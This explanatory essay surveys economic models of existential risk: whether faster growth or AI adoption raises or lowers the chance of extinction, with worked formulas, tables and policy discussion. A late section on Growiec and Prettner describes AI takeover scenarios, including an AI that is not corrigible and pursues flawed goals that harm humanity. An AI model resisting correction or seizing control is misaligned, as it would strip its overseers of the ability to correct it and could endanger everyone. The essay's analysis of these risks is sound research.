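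If growth stopped today and the hazard stayed at its present level, humanity would be more likely to survive each of the next 250 years or so than if it kept growing, because growth raises the hazard to a peak before lowering it. After that, survival is always more likely with growth. The argument for speed therefore applies mainly to people who care about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Faster growth would also give people alive today higher incomes and better medicine, but these welfare benefits don't change the calculation about survival.

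Because the benefit takes centuries to arrive, growth must also last for centuries. With the simulation's parameters, a catastrophe becomes certain unless technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Growth can slow under that condition, but only gradually. At the borderline, it would be 2% a year after 250 years and 1% after 500. In Jones's Empty Planet, where a shrinking population eventually stops producing new ideas, growth slows much faster than that and the hazard never reaches zero. Long-run stagnation is therefore more worrying than its effect on living standards alone would suggest, although a ten-year delay in AI still wouldn't cause stagnation.

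### If existing technology is almost safe

The value of faster growth also depends on how dangerous the world already is. If existing technology poses almost no risk, people lose almost nothing by waiting.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave nuclear war a 0.074% chance of causing extinction by 2100, or about 0.001% a year. If that were the only hazard today, jumping ahead by ten years would remove about 0.01 percentage points of risk, roughly a hundredth of what it removes in the simulation. Stagnation would also be a remote danger, because at 0.001% a year the chance of survival would take more than 40,000 years to fall to 65%.

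A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post about his argument, asked whether speeding up makes sense if risk is low now and a high peak lies ahead. In this model, if the world is going to cross the peak anyway, crossing it faster is safer, however high it is. The commenter's worry is justified if people can stop before reaching the peak or use the time beforehand to lower it. If the present hazard is close to zero, they could spend a very long time lowering the peak at little risk.

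*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligent AI, which might reduce most other risks, tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risk, and to raise it if the risk from AI is low. Ord estimates the total existential risk over a century at about 17%, with 10% from AI and so roughly 7% from everything else. On these figures, a ten-year delay would expose humanity to about 0.7 percentage points of other risk, so it would lower total risk if it reduced the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.3%.

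Even that probably overstates how much risk a delay would add. About half of the non-AI risk in Ord's estimates comes from engineered pandemics, and much of that danger depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. If a delay in AI also slowed the development of new pathogens, less of that risk would build up in the meantime. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add only about 0.03 percentage points of risk per decade on Ord's figures.

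But AI could soon become part of the existing danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes that every month with a powerful model in use carries some risk of losing control, so slowing down after such a model exists means more months of exposure. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how developers use it. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, but 8% if a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development on its usual schedule. Gan bases the scenario on forecasters' judgments, and nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

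## When faster growth raises total risk, and speeding only some technologies

Faster growth lowers total risk when a danger lasts as long as the world stays at a certain level of technology. It may not lower transition risk, such as the danger of deploying a new kind of AI, because people still have to take that step, however quickly they reach it.

### When the danger comes from new inventions

To cover this kind of danger, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress to their hazard rate:

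δ = δ̄A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β

As before, A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself, δ̄ is a constant, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers the hazard. Ȧ is the amount of new technology people introduce in a year. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how much a year's hazard rises when people introduce more technology that year. The exponent α now determines whether advanced inventions are riskier to introduce than simple ones.

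If society doesn't change its precautions, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. It also halves the time the world takes to get through any given range of inventions. The total risk over that range therefore changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

For example, suppose the world is going to introduce ten risky inventions at a rate of one a year, and each carries a 0.4% risk. The hazard adds up to 0.04, which gives a 96.1% chance of survival. If people introduce two a year instead, they finish in five years:

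| ζ | Hazard per year at double speed | Total hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57% | 0.028 | 97.2% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.04 | 96.1% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.08 | 92.3% |

So acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. ζ could be below 1 if several inventions share the same danger, as when two laboratories work with one virus in the same secure building. It could be above 1 if accidents make each other worse; for example, a health agency that can contain one laboratory leak a year might fail to contain two at once. If safety research can't keep up with AI development, that is a reason to expect ζ to be above 1 for AI, but no good estimate of ζ seems to exist for any technology.

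Jones's 2016 model of dangerous inventions, which compares research to Russian roulette, is the case where ζ = 1 and α = −1. Each doubling of technology then carries the same risk, however long it takes. If that risk is 1%, the chance of surviving ten doublings is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, whether they take 350 years at a growth rate of 2% or 70 years at 10%.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom similarly compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A reader of Aschenbrenner's first draft suggested in the forum discussion that faster growth would only mean drawing the balls faster, without changing the chance of a black one. That is right if people would handle each ball the same way whenever they drew it. But if they are getting better over time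 at recognizing black balls and preventing them from doing harm, drawing more slowly reduces the risk.

### When society responds to the danger

The result changes if a planner responds to faster progress by taking more precautions. Once society has started giving up consumption for safety, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

The limit is 5 with the values from their simulation, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, but it is still 1 before society starts making such sacrifices.

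To see why the limit rises so much, suppose ζ is 2. Doubling the speed of progress would then quadruple the yearly hazard if precautions stayed the same. In the model, the planner responds by cutting consumption by 43%, which leaves the yearly hazard only 32% higher than before. The world spends half as long at each level of technology, so total risk falls by about a third.

A 43% cut in consumption would be proportionally larger than the fall in US output during the Great Depression, which was less than a third, and people would have to accept it deliberately for as long as the acceleration lasted. The higher limit is therefore a better guide to what an ideal planner would do than to what any government is likely to do.

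The limit gets stricter as γ rises, falling to 1.5 if γ is 5. When γ is high, each further cut in consumption hurts much more than the last, so the planner doesn't cut much more when progress speeds up. Economists usually estimate γ at 2 or less, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner take as a sign that acceleration lowers transition risk if policy is optimal and safety efforts are already under way.

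The formula also assumes that one precaution can protect against several dangers at once. Suppose society can halve the risk of an experiment by halving its consumption for a year. If it runs two experiments in different years, it has to cut consumption in both years, but if it runs them in the same year, it only has to cut consumption in that year. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works like this, because the same monitoring covers every laboratory in a city, but protective equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings and that other plausible models would probably give less favorable results.

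### The safest speed

If introducing technologies were the only source of danger, the safest policy would be to stop, even in cases where slowing down wouldn't help. In the example of the ten inventions, stopping after three leaves a total hazard of 0.012. Introducing all ten at the slower rate of one every two years leaves the total at 0.04 if ζ is 1 and raises it to 0.057 if ζ is 0.5.

But existing technology is also dangerous. Suppose the world faces an additional hazard of 0.1% a year until all ten inventions are in place, that it is safe afterwards, and that ζ is 2. If people introduce v inventions a year, the total hazard is

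10 × (0.001/v + 0.004v)

The safest speed is one invention every two years, which gives a total risk of 0.04. At one a year, the total is 0.05. At two a year it is 0.085, because the inventions become more dangerous when people rush them. At one every ten years it is 0.104, because the world stays exposed to the old danger for a century. If people stop forever before finishing, the old danger never goes away and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

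This trade-off is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner (December 2025) find that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. In this example, the safest rate is finite because ζ is above 1.

The safest speed depends heavily on how the two dangers compare. If each invention carried a risk of only 0.025%, the safest speed would be two inventions a year instead of one every two years. If instead the old danger were only 0.001% a year, about what the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war implies, the safest speed would be one invention every twenty years. The safest growth rate is above zero in both cases, but the two results would lead to opposite policies.

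### When safety measures don't keep up

Even if existing technology is the only danger, speed can be harmful when safety measures don't speed up too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the level of technology is (1 + t)^k and the hazard rate is

δ = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

The second factor represents tools and policies that make the world safer at a fixed pace, however fast the rest of technology moves. If k is below 1, the hazard falls fast enough that humanity has a chance of surviving forever. If an acceleration raises k above 1, the total hazard becomes infinite and that chance falls to zero.

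For example, let t be the time in centuries and multiply the hazard by 0.1, so that it starts at about 0.1% a year. If k is 0.5, the total hazard is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82%. If technology speeds up so that k is 1.5, the chance of surviving the next thousand years is 63%, the chance of surviving ten thousand is 16%, and in the long run it approaches zero. People living in this world would see the hazard rate fall throughout and might think that all was well, but it would be falling too slowly to keep the total hazard finite.

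A single jump does less harm than a permanent acceleration. If technology suddenly doubled and then followed its old path at twice the level, the total hazard would double to 0.4 and the chance of survival would fall to 67%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect this kind of imbalance with AI. He argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, a point the same reader cited in the forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft. He also thinks that unsafe AI benefits more from extra computing power. If he is right, more money and more chips would speed up work on unsafe AI more than work on safe AI.

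Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that only a severe and lasting policy failure would reverse their conclusion, and this is reasonable for state risk. Even if a government takes too few precautions at every level of technology, faster progress still gets the world through the dangerous levels sooner, as long as the government doesn't take even fewer precautions when progress is fast.

With transition risk, a more ordinary failure can be enough for acceleration to raise total risk. In the example where ζ is 2 and the ideal cut in consumption is 43%, any cut smaller than 29% leaves total risk higher than it was before the acceleration. If a government takes five years to agree on the right precautions, the hazard during those years is up to four times its old level. The case for acceleration therefore depends on governments responding both strongly and quickly, and competition between AI companies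 and between countries makes that less likely.

### Whether progress brings the end closer

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord leaves hazard rates aside and asks, more simply, whether it would be an improvement if a burst of progress permanently put everything a year ahead, including science, wealth, laws and moral attitudes.

The value of advancing progress by a year depends on how humanity ends. If the end has a fixed date, for example because the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final quality, which may be much higher. If progress itself causes the end, for example through an invention that soon kills everyone, the end also comes a year earlier, so people skip a year at today's quality and gain nothing in return.

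Suppose a year of life today is worth 100 points and the final year would be worth 1,000. Advancing progress by a year gains 900 points if the end is fixed and loses 100 if the end moves forward too. If q is the chance that it moves forward, the expected gain is

(1 − q) × 1,000 − 100

which is positive as long as q is below 90%. The potential gain is larger than the potential loss because the final year is so much better than the present one. If life were going to improve by only 10%, the advance would be worthwhile only if q were below about 9%.

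Ord doesn't say which ending is more likely. He argues that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without showing whether it has also shortened humanity's future, and he adds that progress may still be much better than stagnation. People who care little about later generations could favor speed because it brings good things sooner, but Ord finds it troubling to defend progress on the grounds that society neglects its descendants.

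A blog post, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, still favors speeding up. It argues that a civilization that lasts until an outside event destroys it has probably spread farther and governed itself better than one that destroys itself, so more is at stake in the futures where progress helps. The post concedes that this argument fails if, for example, self-inflicted endings are 15 times as likely as outside ones and the futures ended by outside events are only 10 times as valuable. It also concedes that speeding up could make a self-inflicted ending more likely. That is the more serious problem, because humanity could then lose its entire future, not just one year of it.

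Ord's conclusion is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, though the two look very different. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state-risk model, skipping a year also skips that year's danger. If the danger is 0.1% and the future is worth V years of life at today's quality, people gain 0.001 × V years and lose one, so the advance is worthwhile if V is more than 1,000. If the danger comes from inventions and ζ is 1, people still have to introduce the inventions that the skipped year would have brought, so they avoid no danger. If an invention eventually destroys them, they have only lost a year by advancing.

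### What a year of science is worth

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) quantifies a similar choice. It compares a world that carries on as usual with one that stops all science for a year. Matt Clancy, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, worried mainly that advances in biology would let terrorists engineer deadly viruses.

In his model, a year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year. It also accounts for a little over half of the roughly four months by which life expectancy rises each year. But around 2038, the new biology becomes available to terrorists, and everyone's yearly chance of dying rises by d. Pausing science for a year delays both the benefits and the danger. The danger may come first, because a new virus can cross the world in weeks while useful inventions take decades to reach everyone.

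Clancy illustrates the calculation with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. Another year of science exposes both of them to one more year of danger. If that danger kills a fraction d of people a year, the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The extra year of science also makes the grandchild's life about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through longer life. These gains equal the loss when d is about 0.2%, half their sum. In his preferred version of the full model, the break-even value of d is 0.12%. For comparison, COVID-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021, so stopping science would make sense only if the added danger killed a somewhat larger share every year.

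To estimate the real danger, Clancy used forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| How often this equals the COVID-19 deaths of 2021 | Every 48 years | Every 2.5 years |
| Yearly chance that an engineered pandemic causes extinction | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

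Even the experts' figure for deaths is only a third of the limit, so science is clearly worth continuing if we ignore extinction. On that assumption, Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

Including extinction makes the answer much less clear. In one version of the model, using the experts' forecasts, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Scaling that threshold in proportion to the superforecasters' much lower risk would put it above 10,000 years. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, but someone who expects humanity to last millions of years could oppose faster science even using the superforecasters' figures.

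This result is about welfare, so science can pass the test while lowering the chance of survival. By the experts' figures, a year of science that brings the danger forward by a year adds 0.0228 percentage points of extinction risk. Higher incomes and longer lives outweigh that risk only if the future isn't worth too much. But science may eventually make engineered viruses less dangerous, and both groups of forecasters expected the yearly risk to decline after 2050. If faster science also brings that decline forward, it may not lengthen the dangerous period.

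The forecasts are a weak basis for such a precise calculation. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and the forecasts date from 2022, before AI models could give much help with biology. Clancy also leaves out the dangers of AI itself, partly because companies, rather than the universities he studies, drive AI progress. His results therefore can't settle whether to speed up AI.

### Speeding up protection first

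Most of the danger in Clancy's study comes from one part of biology, while the benefits come from all of science, so it would be better to hold back that part and speed up the rest of science. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. He recommends slowing down technologies that increase existential risk and speeding up those that protect against it.

Suppose that a tool for designing pathogens will become available in 10 years and a vaccine that can stop them in 15, and that the risk is 0.2% in each year in between. Different ways of speeding up have very different effects:

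| What speeds up | Pathogen tool arrives | Vaccine arrives | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 15 | 1% |
| Both, to twice the pace | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 0.5% |
| Only the pathogen tool | Year 5 | Year 15 | 2% |
| Only the vaccine | Year 10 | Year 7.5 | None |

General acceleration helps because it shortens the dangerous period, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Speeding up only the vaccine helps more because it eliminates the period. Clancy describes how speeding up one field could instead create a dangerous period that might otherwise never have existed. A philanthropist might make university biology more productive and so bring new bioweapons sooner, while the defenses depend on AI research that has not sped up.

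Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to build technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. Clean indoor air, for example, makes a city harder to infect even if no one has identified the attacker or the virus. He also wants these defenses to work without giving a government or company too much power. In 2025 Buterin also proposed that governments be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if AI became too dangerous.

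In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh treats extinction risk as a contest between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. For engineered pandemics, he would slow the growth of dangerous capability by having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and making laboratories more secure. He would build up defenses with sewage monitoring, rapid tests and vaccine technologies that can be quickly adapted to new diseases. For AI, the defenses include better ways to test models and understand how they reach decisions.

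Someone who accepts the escape argument could apply the same idea to the causes of collapse. A program might use narrow AI tools, which do one kind of task, to develop batteries, drought-tolerant crops, or new antibiotics. It wouldn't need an AI that could run a company or improve itself.

Such a program could be better than general acceleration even if it prevented fewer collapses. Suppose again that one civilizational collapse in ten is terminal and that speeding up all technology cuts the chance of a collapse from 20% to 5%. This removes 1.5 percentage points of existential risk. If it also adds one point of takeover risk, the net gain is about half a point. Narrow tools might cut the chance of collapse only to 10%, which removes one point of existential risk. But if they add only 0.1 points of takeover risk, the net gain is 0.9 points. General acceleration passes the break-even test here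 but is still the worse choice. Defenders of the escape argument therefore have to show that speeding up all technology is better than speeding up only the technologies that address the collapse.

### Whether people can separate technologies

In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He noted that governments that tried to keep military science separate from other science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time.

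Leigh describes how researchers altered the mousepox virus, making it much deadlier to mice and weakening the protection they got from vaccination. Another team assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered for about $100,000. The knowledge that helps people design a vaccine can also help them design a virus that escapes it, so a narrow AI model that works only on proteins can still be dangerous.

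AI safety research has the same problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its behavior. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into popular products, which brought more money and competition into the field.

These examples show that basic research is hard to divide into safe and dangerous kinds, because a discovery could still lead to many different technologies. Products that are close to use are often easier to separate. Air filters and stockpiles of masks don't help anyone make a virus. Screening orders for synthetic DNA slows attackers far more than honest researchers, most of whom don't need the sequences of deadly viruses. In energy, a better transmission line or a cheaper battery adds little to the danger from AI.

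Speeding up only some technologies is difficult with AI that can do research, because developing it faster to get better batteries could speed up everything else as well. Using existing AI models to design batteries is much more selective.

Even temporary separation can help. Clancy points out that the few years von Neumann thought possible could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world. In the vaccine example, getting the vaccine five years sooner, or the pathogen tool five years later, removes the whole danger. Once the vaccine exists, the tool's eventual spread matters much less.

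### Who would do the choosing

Companies are unlikely to develop technologies in the safest order on their own. Leigh argues that a company keeps much of the profit from a more capable product, while the benefits of a safety method spread to rivals, other countries and people who aren't born yet, none of whom pay the company for it. Markets therefore produce too much dangerous capability and too little defense.

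Governments can correct this with grants, prizes, safety rules and promises to buy a vaccine if someone develops it. But they have weak incentives too. Each country can hope that another will pay for the protection, and voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a pandemic. Officials may also choose badly, because they would have to predict which discoveries will be dangerous, and companies that wanted subsidies would describe their products as defensive.

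Speeding up protective technologies is politically easier than slowing down dangerous ones. One country can pay for better vaccines or sewage monitoring without asking anyone's permission, and other countries benefit even if they do nothing. Slowing down a dangerous technology works only to the extent that the restrictions cover everyone who could develop it. From 2014 to 2017, for example, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could have made influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause showed that a government can single out a narrow kind of research, but it applied only to government-funded work, so laboratories with other funding could continue.

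Philanthropists can act faster than governments, and their money can make a noticeable difference in small fields such as AI safety and pandemic prevention. Leigh suggests that a medium-sized country such as Australia should specialize in one area, such as biosecurity or testing AI systems, and share its results. Neither philanthropists nor such a country would need to know exactly how dangerous AI is, because sewage monitoring and better tests of AI models are useful under almost any forecast.

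## How much extinction risk an economic gain can justify

People often accept a small risk of death for money, for example by taking a dangerous job because it pays well. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction they should accept for much faster economic growth. The break-even condition for collapse and takeover depends only on humanity's chance of surviving. Jones also counts how well people live, so his analysis can justify a gamble that lowers that chance.

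### When to switch off the AI

In Jones's simplest model, people can run an advanced AI for as long as they like and then switch it off. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a risk δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). To keep things simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that consumption then stays at c forever. People should therefore choose the T that maximizes

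e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the utility of consuming c, and death has a utility of zero.

Running the AI for another short period dt brings a chance δ dt of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by gc dt, which adds gc u′(c) dt to utility, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The extra time is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the expected loss:

gc u′(c) > δu(c)

Now let v(c) = u(c)/(c u′(c)), which is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Dividing both sides by δc u′(c) shows that people should stop when

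v(c) = g/δ

Jones estimates v for the United States from the $10 million that policymakers typically assign to the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. A year of life is then worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000, so v is about 6. If the AI produces 10% growth a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10, and people should run it until they are rich enough for v to reach 10.

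How long that takes depends on risk aversion, γ. If we count today's consumption as 1, v equals 6 + ln c when γ is 1 (logarithmic, or "log", utility) and 7c − 1 when γ is 2. With log utility, ln c has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. With γ at 2, it only has to grow by 57%. The working-paper version, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives these results:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption when people stop | Years of running the AI | Total chance of extinction |
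|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should switch the AI off at once for every γ in the table. With growth of 10%, an AI is worth starting only if its risk is at most about 1.7% a year.

Under log utility, small changes in the risk greatly change how long people should run the AI. At 1.5% a year, the answer is less than 7 years instead of 40. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration, and nobody can estimate the danger from AI to within half a percentage point a year, so the model is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making it.

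The decision also depends on who makes it. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and should accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should accept less than 0.8%. Poorer countries might therefore be more willing to take the gamble, as Jones told SIEPR, and so might AI entrepreneurs if they are unusually tolerant of risk. But people can't choose their own level of extinction risk the way they choose a job, because whoever deploys the AI chooses for everyone.

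### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

Jones's second model replaces the repeated gambles of his Russian roulette model with a single one. People either adopt the AI and face a one-time risk that it immediately kills everyone, or never use it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year forever and 1% of people die each year. Jones discounts the future by another 1% a year, after allowing for births. The highest acceptable risk makes expected welfare with AI equal to welfare without it.

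| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds little when γ is 2 or more because utility has a ceiling. With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If people would otherwise stay at today's level forever, they should accept a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%, to reach the ceiling immediately. But ordinary growth would take them toward the ceiling anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%. At 2% a year, consumption doubles in 35 years, bringing utility to 6.5.

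If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling. Infinite consumption would then justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. His answer for growth this extreme therefore depends mostly on whether there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life.

That limit might not be fixed. Tom Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, cites Philip Trammell's objection that new products could raise it. No amount of money could have bought an antibiotic in 1800. If AI invents things as valuable as antibiotics, treating its benefits as more of today's goods understates them, and people should accept more risk than the table suggests.

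### Why longer lives change the answer

In the model, halving mortality would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite consumption does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones (2025) explains in lecture slides that each person dies either of cancer or of AI, so only the total risk matters.

A simple calculation that ignores consumption explains most of the 25% to 30% limit. With 1% mortality and a 1% discount rate, a constant stream of utility is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its yearly amount. Cutting mortality to 0.5% raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 times. That is a third more, so people would break even if they accepted a 25% chance of losing all of it. Faster growth raises the limit by a few percentage points.

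The calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases, but Jones acknowledges that many people consider the two cases different, and that counting extinction as worse could lower the limits. The result also requires AI to halve the death rate from all other causes, and curing one rare cancer would barely change that rate.

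Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. If γ is 2 and AI doesn't extend lives, lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% in Jones's model cuts the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more future welfare is at stake and the ceiling on utility still limits the gain. If AI also halves mortality, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The combined rate of discounting and mortality is then 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, so the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much.

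Much of that increase comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In another example, he fixes the number of people born each year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population only once, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare accepts a risk of up to 50%, rather than 91%. Anyone who doubts that a larger population makes up for a chance of extinction has reason to reject both figures. Nick Bostrom's argument about longer lives instead concerns people who are already alive.

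### When a planner would reject transformative AI

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach much stricter conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They study transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect it to produce explosive growth only if it also takes over the most important decisions, because human decision-makers would slow growth down. They call this a takeover even when people hand over control willingly, and an AI with the right goals could then make everyone rich.

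Their scenarios depend on four probabilities. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over with probability p₂. Its goals are wrong from the start with probability p₃. Even if they start out right, p₄ is the chance that the AI is not "corrigible", meaning that it won't correct its own goals when new circumstances or new knowledge show that they are flawed. After a takeover, people could no longer correct them. The total chance of doom is

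p₁p₂[p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄]

If all four probabilities are 50%, the chance of doom is 19% and the chance of a good takeover is about 6%. If AI is certain to arrive, p₂ and p₃ are 30%, and p₄ is 50%, the chance of doom is almost the same, but the chance of a good takeover is nearly 11%. Two people who agree on the chance of doom can therefore disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

Growiec and Prettner describe several ways a takeover could go wrong. An AI might care about something other than people and take the energy they need. It might pursue a goal that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water. It might count something lethal as a benefit, like a drug that makes people blissful before it kills them. The side effects of rapid growth might build up until they become deadly. Or the AI might stop working after people had forgotten how to live without it.

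To find out how much of this danger is acceptable, they imagine a benevolent planner who compares AI-driven growth of 30% a year with ordinary growth of 1.75%. With a discount rate of 3%, their results are:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
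| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as realistic. At that value, the planner also rejects any AI whose yearly extinction hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption. The planner accepts a hazard that levels off only if it does so below about 0.009% a year. The planner tolerates delayed failures a little more. If the chance of immediate extinction is 0.003%, the planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance that the AI turns out not to be corrigible and kills everyone 50 years later.

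These limits are much lower than Jones's mainly because Growiec and Prettner put a far higher value on life. They assume that death and subsistence have the same utility, but their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. If the average person consumes $47,000 a year, subsistence is one dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. With γ at 2, it is worth 47,000 years of consumption, or roughly $2 billion.

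With Jones's value of life and the other assumptions unchanged, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction rises from 0.28% to about 16% when γ is 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% when γ is 2. A planner would still reject an AI as dangerous as the one Christiano or Irving expects. But the claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe before anyone builds it depends on a value of life that few people act on when they choose between safety and money.

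### If waiting is dangerous too

Jones's basic model treats not using AI as safe, in that humanity can't go extinct or get poorer once people switch the AI off. In the second model, a world without AI keeps growing by 2% a year forever. Supporters of the escape argument would reject both assumptions, so it matters how much the answer depends on them.

The table below shows results from Jones's second model under different assumptions about what happens without AI. In every row γ is 2, and AI would bring 10% growth but no reduction in ordinary mortality.

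| What happens without AI | Highest acceptable one-time risk from AI |
|---|---|
| 2% growth and no danger | 4.9% |
| Consumption stays at today's level | 12% |
| Consumption halves for good | 27% |
| 2% growth, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction that AI would end | 9.6% |
| 2% growth, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction that AI would end | 38% |

A certain and permanent halving of consumption is an extreme forecast. If the halving has only a 20% chance of happening, and growth otherwise continues at 2%, the limit on acceptable extinction risk is about 9%. That is still almost twice Jones's original figure. Nobody dies in this collapse, so a test that counts only survival would give it no weight. The escape argument is therefore stronger as an argument about welfare than as one about survival, provided that AI would prevent the collapse.

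The same condition applies to the danger of extinction. If the 0.1% yearly risk continues after people adopt AI, the limit is about 5.0%, barely higher than in a safe world. *The Economics of p(doom)* explains that this is because a constant danger that AI doesn't affect works like a higher discount rate. Growiec and Prettner add that AI could reduce the danger from other sources by designing vaccines, or increase it by designing pathogens.

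All of these limits apply to a choice between now and never. If people can wait while researchers make the AI safer, they should be much more cautious. Suppose that deploying a superintelligent system either kills everyone, with probability r, or ends every other danger. Until then, the world faces a hazard δ, and safety research reduces r at a proportional rate λ (lambda). Waiting a little longer lowers the risk from the AI by λr per year. It also adds a yearly risk δ of losing the 1 − r chance of success. If only survival matters, people should wait while λr is greater than δ(1 − r), and deploy the system when

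r = δ/(δ + λ)

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and safety research that cuts the risk from deployment, r, by 10% a year, they should wait until r is about 1%. If r is 10% today, that takes 23 years and gives a chance of survival of about 97%, compared with 90% if they deploy immediately. If safety research has stopped making progress, λ is zero and waiting only adds danger, unless people can reduce the background hazard in some other way.

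A government may face a higher hazard than humanity does. Suppose it sees a 1% chance each year that a rival will destroy it. By the same formula, it should deploy the system once r falls to about 9%, long before deployment would be best for everyone else. Sharing a safety technique could then backfire. If the technique cut the risk from 15% to 8%, the government might deploy the system when it would otherwise have waited, even though humanity would be safer if it waited for the risk to fall to 1%.

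Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while its risk is still falling. In his second model, with γ at 2 and 10% growth, people should accept a one-time risk of 4.9% if the only alternative is never to use AI. If safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, they should wait until it falls to about 1.6% at today's incomes. If AI would also halve mortality, the option to wait lowers the limit from 29% to roughly 5.5%. Most of the high limits in Jones's table apply only if the alternative is giving up AI forever, so they are a poor guide to how much risk to accept this year.

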